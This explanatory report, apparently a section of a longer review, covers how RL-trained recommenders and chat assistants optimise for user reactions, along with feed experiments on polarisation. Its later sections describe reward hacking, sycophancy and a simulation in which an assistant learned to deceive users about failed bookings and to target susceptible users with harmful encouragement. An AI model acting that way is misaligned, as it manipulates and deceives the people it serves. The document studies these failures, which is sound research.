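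The choice of reward also changed how people used the feed. In one experiment, the team used only a prediction of whether the user would view the video as the reward. With 32 candidates per request, RL raised time in the app from 0.10 per cent below the old system's level to 0.39 per cent above it, but lowered the number of videos people watched from 4.18 per cent below the old system's level to 9.87 per cent below. The team warns that longer viewing does not necessarily mean better recommendations.

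OneRec also tended to show more videos from content farms, accounts that mostly repackage other people's clips. Once the company decided that this mattered, its engineers reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share of the feed exceeded a target. The change cut the videos' exposure by 9.59 per cent, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

### Gaming the reward model

A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained with RL can learn to exploit them. For example, if the reward model overrates videos with a certain kind of cover picture, the policy will learn to recommend those videos even if viewers soon swipe them away. Researchers call this reward hacking.

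The OneRec team compared two ways of generating candidates for training. Using the current policy instead of a fixed earlier version raised the reward model's score by 5.6 per cent, but time in the app by only 0.04 per cent. The team attributes the difference to a poorly defined reward, which led to "slight reward hacking".

This differs from user tampering because the policy exploits errors in a prediction without having to change the person. It can still make the feed worse, since the person gets videos that get high scores only from the reward model.

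Newer research still has this problem. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, take their reward from a fixed "teacher" model and describe such signals as imperfect proxies. Their method makes training more stable on public datasets but does not correct the teacher's errors.

### OneRec-V2 and actual reactions

Kuaishou's next version learned from what users actually did. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) gives two reasons for the change: a policy could game the reward model, and scoring newly generated videos took too much computation to do for more than 1 per cent of users.

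The new reward is based mainly on viewing time, which has a problem of its own. A long video can collect more seconds than a short one even if the viewer likes it less. OneRec-V2 therefore compares each video with others of similar length that the same person has watched:

**q = share of those earlier videos that she watched for no longer than this one**

In each batch of training data, roughly the top quarter of videos, ranked by q, receive a reward of +1. Any video the user pressed "dislike" on receives −1, and the rest have no effect on training.

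Suppose a user watches 18 seconds of a 20-second clip and 60 seconds of a four-minute video. The longer video has more raw viewing time. But q might be 0.8 for the clip if she watches most short clips for less than 18 seconds, and 0.4 for the longer video if she usually watches more than a minute of a four-minute video. With a cut-off of 0.75, only the clip would earn +1.

This design gives the system little incentive to change users. About a quarter of videos earn +1 however long people watch overall, so the system cannot raise its total reward by making everyone watch everything for longer. It is also trained to maximise reward only on the current video, not on later ones. However, the company judged each version mainly by how much time users spent in the app, which could favour versions that change users gradually.

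The team argues that rewards based on users' own reactions avoid reward hacking. These rewards remove the reward model's errors, but viewing time is still a proxy, since someone may watch a clip to the end because it upsets them.

The team compared the two kinds of reward in live tests. These are the results on the main app, relative to the first OneRec:

| Measure | Reward model | Users' reactions | Both |
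|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

All three versions used the new model design, which accounts for part of the gains. Users spent almost the same time in the app under each reward, but they made far more comments and forwards under the reward model, which counts several kinds of response. A larger version trained only on users' reactions then raised time in the app by 0.467 per cent on the main app and 0.741 per cent on Lite, in a one-week test on 5 per cent of traffic.

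Only some of the requests in that test went to OneRec-V2. When the team sent it every request from a separate 1 per cent group, comments on the main app rose by 29 per cent, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7 per cent on the main app and 36.7 per cent on Lite. The reward measured how viewers reacted and gave no weight to whether new videos reached viewers, which matters to the people who make them.

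OneRec-V2 still does not directly optimise long-term value. The team says the system relies on rules that link short-term reactions to long-term results, and that it plans to train later versions to optimise long-term value directly.

### Live streams and longer horizons

Two other systems from Kuaishou's engineers already look further ahead. Both ran on Kwai, the company's international app, and both concern live streams.

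Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live Stream Allocation in Feed*, trained a policy to decide, each time a user requests more videos, whether to insert a live stream. The reward was

**seconds spent on the live stream − 0.1 × average seconds per video**

With a discount factor of 0.9 per request, a reward ten requests away counts for about a third of its value. In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy for five days on over 20 million users, alongside a version with a discount factor of 0 and a rule that always inserted a stream. The changes are relative to an earlier RL system:

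| Version | Time on live streams | Time in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Always insert a stream | +34.6% | −1.062% |
| Immediate reward only | −2.934% | −0.117% |
| Longer horizon | +7.431% | +0.121% |

Retention moved in the same direction as time in the app. Liu and colleagues say the short-sighted version inserted streams more greedily. A longer horizon discouraged unwelcome interruptions because they could reduce later viewing. A short horizon can therefore make a feed worse for its users, even though it removes an incentive for the system to change them. But the evidence is limited, because the test lasted only five days and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

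Li and colleagues' system has a much longer horizon. It tracks the relationship between one viewer and one creator, and rewards clicks, substantial views, follows and virtual gifts. It counts rewards from one interaction to the next, however much time passes between them. If it predicts that a viewer will follow a creator and later send gifts, it can move that creator's streams up the viewer's feed.

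Learning over such periods is difficult. The engineers could match an interaction with the next one between the same two people in only 47 per cent of cases. They trained another model to predict the missing next states, so the policy learns partly from predictions of how relationships will develop.

Kwai used the system from July to October 2024 to increase its revenue, with over 20 million users in the treatment group. Revenue rose by 38.64 per cent, with a confidence interval from 13.43 to 60.31 per cent. Such a wide interval in so large a group suggests that a small number of heavy spenders strongly influenced the result. The interval is also not centred on the estimate, although the stated method would require it to be.

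The number of people sending gifts in a week rose by only 5.37 per cent. If the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 32 per cent more. The published measures do not show how many givers found creators they were happy to support and how many spent more than they later thought wise.

### A successor in Brazil

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system on Kwai in Brazil. Separate parts of the model handle watch time, sharing and new content, and the system fixes how many candidate videos each part may supply. RL trains only the watch-time part. The reward is how far a user's viewing time for a video is above or below her recent average, so the horizon is again a single video.

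In a seven-day test, time in the app rose by 0.37 per cent compared with the single-model OneRec, and the measure for new content rose by 2.09 per cent. The test added all three parts at once, so it does not show how much RL contributed. The pipeline that includes this model supplies candidates for 57 per cent of what users see, and other models then do the final ranking.

### What a gain in retention reveals

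Retention is the share of users who come back within a given time. Companies value it because it drives their daily audience. The table lists each system's reported gains and the horizon of its RL reward. Where there are two figures for OneRec, the second is for Lite.

| System | Horizon | Compared with | Change in people returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Many visits | Automated search for weights | Next day +0.053%; seventh day +0.063% |
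| Liu and colleagues | Roughly the next 10 to 20 requests | Earlier RL system | +0.086% |
| Li and colleagues, on short videos | Later contacts between a viewer and a creator | Existing ranking | Weekly +0.021% |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, with selection | One video | Old multi-stage system | Seven-day measure +0.05%; +0.08% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | One video | First OneRec | Seven-day measure +0.069%; +0.034% |
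| Wang and colleagues | One video | Single-model OneRec | Seventh day +0.19% |

The measures and comparisons differ too much to rank the systems. But systems rewarded only for the reaction to a single video also brought more people back, so higher retention does not show that a system has learned to plan for it.

If 80 per cent of users normally return the next day, a relative gain of 0.053 per cent means about four more people return in every 10,000. The gain doesn't show why they returned. The feed may have become better at finding videos they already liked, strengthened their habit of opening the app, or changed their tastes to suit what it offers.

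Cai and colleagues attribute the slow rise they observed over 100 days to the policy's training, but the users had also spent those 100 days with the new feed, which may have changed their tastes. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the finished policy to a new group of users. An immediate gain would suggest that the policy had become better at matching videos to users, while a gain that built up again over weeks would suggest that the users were changing. Researchers could then show new and long-standing users the same random videos to see whether their tastes differed.

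None of the Kuaishou papers reports a test of this kind, or a survey asking users whether they preferred the new feed. Li and colleagues define "user satisfaction" as session length, watch time and click rate, so by their definition a person who watches longer counts as more satisfied.

### What other platforms have published

Other companies have published partial accounts. Pinterest's engineers, for example, have described PinRec, which Wang and colleagues say tailors a single model to the outcomes wanted in different parts of the app. TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat do not appear to have published a comparable account of their main feeds, with an RL reward, its horizon and the results of live tests. It is therefore unclear whether those feeds use RL and, if they do, whether their rewards resemble Kuaishou's. Without such accounts, outsiders can study only what the feeds show and how people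 respond.

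## What experiments show about feeds and their users

Researchers outside a platform usually can't see how it trains its feed, but they can change what the feed shows to some users and compare those users with others. Several experiments since 2020 have done this, mainly with American users and political content. They produced clear changes in what people saw and did, and smaller, less consistent changes in what they felt and thought.

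Most of these experiments compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Many report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile.

### What users see

Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension for a study by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

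The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Ratings by the language model GPT-4 showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend only on how users read the tweets.

A later experiment on the same platform, by then called X, recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found these shares:

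| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months in the autumn of 2020. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

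### Facebook's emergency measures

That last figure is disputed, because Facebook changed its algorithm during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the presidential election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The comparison group therefore had a feed with unusual safeguards for part of the study, which Guess and colleagues did not report.

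Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency measures from a separate Facebook dataset, in which untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent between early November 2020 and early March 2021. If the measures caused all of this fall and were in force throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed would normally have had about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than the 40.9 per cent less measured in the experiment. The true correction is uncertain because the measures covered only part of the experiment, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge in election misinformation may have hidden some of the measures' effect.

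The dispute is partly about disclosure. Facebook had said publicly that it was changing the algorithm, but according to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said the researchers had not discussed this widely. The original authors replied in a letter to *Science*. Whatever the right correction is, the experiment spent much of its length comparing a chronological feed with Facebook's emergency feed, which limits its findings about attitudes too.

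### What users do

In both large experiments, algorithmic ranking made people use the platform more. When Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, the users' engagement fell. On X, the effect was clearest in people who switched the algorithm on.

Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off because X let users choose their feed. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users, 24 per cent of whom were already using the chronological feed, and randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people. Among those who began with the chronological feed, 82.1 per cent of the people assigned to the algorithm said afterwards that they used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8 per cent of those assigned to keep the chronological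 feed. Switching the algorithm off reduced an index of engagement by only 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. If the switchers had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it. The algorithm's effect can therefore persist through the accounts a user follows, even if her tastes have not changed.

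People's choices also depend on what a recommender offers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new video from four recommendations. A slanted version offered three videos that took the same side as the previous video and one that took the other side, while a balanced version offered two from each side.

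With the slanted version, liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points as a share of what liberals watched and fell by 12 points as a share of what conservatives watched. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the site offered more videos from one side, so the change in viewing is not evidence that the recommender changed what people wanted.

### What users feel and what they say they want

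Milli and colleagues asked users how each tweet made them feel. The tweets the algorithm selected made them angrier (0.27 SD), but also slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected more happiness and fewer negative emotions, because companies test whether their algorithms keep people coming back.

Users also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) than those in the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets lower (0.18 SD), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform.

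Ranking by what users say they want has a drawback too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by these stated preferences and took the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

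The best evidence that a feed changes its users' moods comes from *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added more for others.

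People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale while using the feed, and people who saw more of them rated it about 5 points higher. Sadness ratings changed by about 4 points in the same directions. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so the effects were probably brief.

### What users think about politics

Several of the studies measured affective polarisation, or dislike of people in the opposing party. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals came close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17), but the opposite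 treatments had opposite effects in two separate comparisons. The researchers equate the changes to about three years of the national trend in polarisation, though they did not test whether they would last.

Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Based on the reported percentages, one treatment removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the other added about four, yet the effects were almost the same size. Adding a hostile post may have a larger effect than removing one, or the similarity may be due to chance.

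Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in political attitudes. Their confidence intervals for affective polarisation extended only about 0.03 SD either side, so the experiment would have detected fairly small effects. In related experiments on Facebook, researchers removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources. According to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, the only significant effect of removing reshares was that people knew less about the news.

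On X, affective polarisation and party loyalty didn't change either, but views on current issues did. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and current events (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

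Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. The estimated change in the index was 0.02 SD, and the reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps explain the result on Facebook and Instagram, where researchers had tested only switching the algorithm off. Users may have kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure, which could partly explain the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

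The slanted recommendations that Liu and colleagues tested had little effect on opinions. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. The opening video had more effect. Moderates randomly assigned a liberal or conservative one ended up with different views, so the study could detect persuasion. In a fourth experiment, people watched increasingly extreme videos without being able to choose them. Liu and colleagues report that none of these changes to the recommendations had a substantial effect on attitudes.

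### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to the feed | Exposure | Result for political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Algorithm against newest first, Twitter | About 20 tweets | Felt worse about opponents (0.17 SD) straight after reading |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added, X | Seven days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
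| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off, X | Seven weeks | On: more conservative on current issues. Off: no measurable change |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted against balanced recommendations, imitation YouTube | 23 minutes on average | Little or no change |

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked for a reaction to each tweet, which is much easier to change than a general attitude weeks later. Similarly, the X experiment changed opinions about recent news but not party loyalty. Neil Malhotra, who co-wrote the 2020 study, told Stanford GSB that attitudes are "very sticky". He added that people who find a feed less engaging may turn to cable television or other websites, where they can also find polarising material.

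The treatments also differed in how precisely they targeted the suspected cause. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position or number of hostile posts. Replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed, for instance, reduced engagement but increased exposure to untrustworthy sources.

The results also depend on the platform and the period. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, but another platform's might promote different ones. X's new ownership may not explain the conservative tilt, since Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar one when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016. Facebook's emergency measures show that a single platform's feed can change within weeks.

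All these experiments changed the feeds of individual users and left the rest of the network alone. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write them, and a user with a chronological feed who follows those people will still see the angrier posts. Comparing her with other users would miss this effect, and only an experiment that changed the feed for whole communities could capture it.

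Experiments could also miss slow effects. Boxell and others estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or less than 0.03 SD a year. A three-month experiment with a margin of error of 0.03 SD could miss an effect that mattered over a decade. However, the rise began long before social media existed, which is a reason to doubt that these platforms caused most of it. Boxell and others also found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

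### Whether reinforcement learning is responsible

None of these five studies compares a feed trained by RL with one trained in another way. Milli and colleagues say that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Training a model to make such predictions is supervised learning, and the resulting ranking can favour angry tweets simply because people are likely to reply to them.

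Two of the experiments changed feeds without adding a learning algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues used a fixed rule for moving posts, and Liu and colleagues fixed the ratio of liberal to conservative recommendations. Piccardi and colleagues' rule changed people's feelings towards the other party, so a shift in users' attitudes is not evidence that RL caused it.

The studies support one premise of the argument about RL, that what a feed shows can change people. They provide much less evidence on whether such changes increase engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts when they added or removed hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Training an algorithm to maximise engagement might therefore lead it to show more politics, but not to make users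 hate their opponents. The experiment was too small to rule out modest gains in engagement from hostile posts, which a large platform could detect.

On X, the algorithm increased both engagement and conservative opinions, but this does not show that the change in opinions increased engagement. People may have used X more because the posts were more entertaining, and the political posts may have changed their views as a side effect.

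Milli and colleagues note that platforms use A/B tests to find algorithms that improve retention, so even a supervised ranker may have an outer loop that reveals a hidden incentive. The live-stream test on Kwai, described in the previous section, varied an RL system's horizon directly, but its results covered viewing time and retention, not changes in what users wanted.

Experiments with automated accounts can separate the recommender's behaviour from the user's choices. Liu and colleagues describe research by Hosseinmardi and others in which bots copied real people's viewing histories and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extreme history. However, bots have no tastes to change, so they cannot show how recommendations affect a person.

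### An experiment that could settle the question

A platform could randomly assign each new user to one of three feeds with the same available posts, user data and measure of engagement. The first would rank posts by supervised predictions, the second would use RL but count only immediate rewards, and the third would use RL with a horizon of several months. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the training method, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the horizon. The platform would have to avoid or record any other changes during the test.

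After six months, half the users of each RL feed would switch to the other one. The invented figures below show how researchers could then separate better selection from changes in users:

| Minutes a day after the switch | Users who had the short-horizon feed | Users who had the long-horizon feed |
|---|---|---|
| Now on the short-horizon feed | 60 | 63 |
| Now on the long-horizon feed | 61 | 64 |

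In this example, using the long-horizon feed now adds one minute, whichever feed people had before. Having used it for the previous six months adds three minutes, whichever feed they have now, so most of the gain comes from changes in the users. This conclusion depends on both feeds having equally informative records about each person, because otherwise the effect of better records could be mistaken for a change in tastes. Researchers could collect such records by holding regular sessions in which everyone sees the same random posts, which would also show whether tastes had changed. They could also survey people about whether they welcomed the change.

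This would show that a longer horizon changes users more, but not that the system chose posts because of that change. To test for user tampering, engineers could train another long-horizon policy on a model of users whose tastes never change. Posts that only the original policy favours may have been chosen because they change users' tastes. Researchers could then show these posts to randomly chosen new users and measure whether the posts shift their tastes in a way that increases later engagement.

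An experiment would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in an attitude, if it did not adjust for their earlier answers. Randomising whole communities, to include the effects of friends and popular accounts, would require more people.

### Compulsive use

The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram provide causal evidence that algorithmic ranking increases use. Use is compulsive only when people keep using a platform despite wanting to stop. Someone who spends an extra ten minutes a day on a feed may be enjoying it, so time spent cannot measure compulsion.

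In eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an article by AFP, Macquarie University neuroscientist Mark Williams says platforms have built features that keep people online longer than they intend. Quynh Hoang, a lecturer at the University of Leicester, argues that unpredictable rewards create a compulsive cycle of seeking and anticipation. The article also mentions research in the journal *Cureus* that found social media can create dependence similar to substance addiction.

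These explanations are plausible, but the article cites no randomised comparison to support them. A link between heavy use and symptoms of dependence could arise because feeds cause the symptoms, because people who already struggle with self-control use feeds more, or because loneliness or poor sleep contributes to both. The experts also blame endless scrolling and notifications, and an experiment that changes only the ranking of posts cannot test the effects of those features.

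The evidence on what users want is mixed. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, which the AFP article also cites, only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. Most people may like them, but someone with a compulsive habit might also say they would keep them on. In the X experiment, switching on the algorithm increased engagement but had no significant effect on wellbeing over seven weeks. That is some evidence against widespread short-term harm, but an average could hide a small group who had lost control of their use.

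A more direct test would be to ask people each morning how long they want to spend on a feed, randomly assign the ranking method, and record how far they go over that time. If people went further over their intended time with one ranking method, while the intended time itself stayed the same, that would be causal evidence that the method makes use harder to control.

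## Chat assistants trained on users' reactions

People now ask chat assistants such as ChatGPT about their health, studies and relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 12 per cent of American teenagers and over 20 per cent of young adults turned to chatbots for personal support. A chat assistant writes each reply for one person, using whatever that person has told it about themselves, whereas a social media feed chooses among existing posts and PEARL chose among messages that people had written or checked.

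Some developers train chat assistants on users' reactions to the assistants' replies. The main concern is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Training can produce sycophancy without any incentive to change people. If a user gives a thumbs-up to replies that agree with her, agreement earns reward immediately, whether or not it affects her later views.

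### From a reaction to a changed reply

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then use RL to improve its replies. The state is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the reward is a score for that reply.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on the judgements of paid raters. A rater compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one, following written guidelines. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, typically with the formula

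**P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. RL then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Users normally see only one reply, so they cannot make this comparison. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how a team at Meta trained on their reactions instead:

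1. The team chose a signal. Possible signals included a thumbs-up, whether the user continued the conversation, and whether she came back the next day. They picked the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply from the Meta AI assistant.
2. They labelled past replies 1 if they had received a heart and 0 if they had not, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart.
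3. The assistant generated four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and training made replies like the best one more likely.

A single reaction is harder to interpret than a comparison, because a heart may be a response to something earlier in the conversation. But in a test on a public dataset, Han and colleagues found that training on separate labels reduced the reward model's accuracy by only 3 per cent.

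User feedback also has practical advantages over feedback from raters. Liu (2023) notes in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that raters' judgements are expensive to collect and that raters often disagree. Han and colleagues add that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

An assistant usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so training can teach it to exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. But a user reveals things about herself as she talks, so training on users' reactions can teach the assistant which replies work on people like her. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether this would happen.

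### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues used no real users. Language models played the users and rated the replies. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the assistant towards the replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, and then repeated the process. They used four settings:

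| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Hiding the fact that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
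| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including a version with 27 billion parameters.

The setting with risky actions comes closest to the general argument about RL, because the assistant earned better ratings later by changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience after choosing the harmful action. In the therapy setting, users wanted encouragement from the start, so the assistant only had to supply it.

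At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only a minority did. These users' background information suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

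A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. In a population of 1,000 users, 20 are susceptible and give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time and to good advice 10 per cent of the time. The other 980 approve of good advice 70 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 10 per cent of the time. Giving everyone good advice gets 688 thumbs-up, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 116. Giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users, and good advice to the rest, gets 704, so training favours that policy if the assistant can recognise the susceptible users. A developer who looked only at the average approval rate would see a slight improvement, from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent.

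Standard tests could miss the problem too. On published tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored much the same as they had before training. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the differences between the scores before and after training disappeared.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed examples from safety training into the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced one kind of deception with another. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather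 in New York.

The simulation shows that training can find susceptible users who reward harmful replies, if such users exist. It can't show how many real people reward such replies. The results also cover only conversations of one or two steps, because training over as many as ten steps was unstable.

Some related evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and others, from about the same time, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each reported that replies became more flattering or more cheerful when they trained assistants on real users' reactions, but neither report includes a test of whether the worst replies went to the most susceptible users. The evidence for such targeting therefore still comes from simulation.

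### Meta's "Love" reactions

Meta's team trained three versions of an assistant based on Llama 3. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but gave different weights to predicted hearts. The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million messages. The rows on hearts and goodbyes show how often each appeared in replies, and the other three come from tests on fixed sets of prompts:

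| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The highest weight increased hearts by 28 per cent but lowered the helpfulness score by 16 per cent. The smaller increase, of 9.7 per cent, is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because Han and colleagues treated every message as independent, although one user can send many messages and hearts.

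The rise in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had typed only "ok" or gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. We would not expect an assistant rewarded for time spent chatting to develop this habit of saying goodbye, because repeated goodbyes are unlikely to hold people's attention.

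Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

Meta's team had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to retention. When new users gave hearts to a share of the assistant's first-day replies that was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still using it in the second week were 8 per cent higher. But people who already like an assistant are more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would improve retention. The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention.

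### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Three days after the release, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version.

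OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

A simple calculation shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while predicted user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings have a weight of w and the main reward 1 − w, then with these scores fixed, the honest reply gets the higher total when w is below 0.4 and the flattering one does when w is above 0.4. OpenAI has not disclosed the weights it used.

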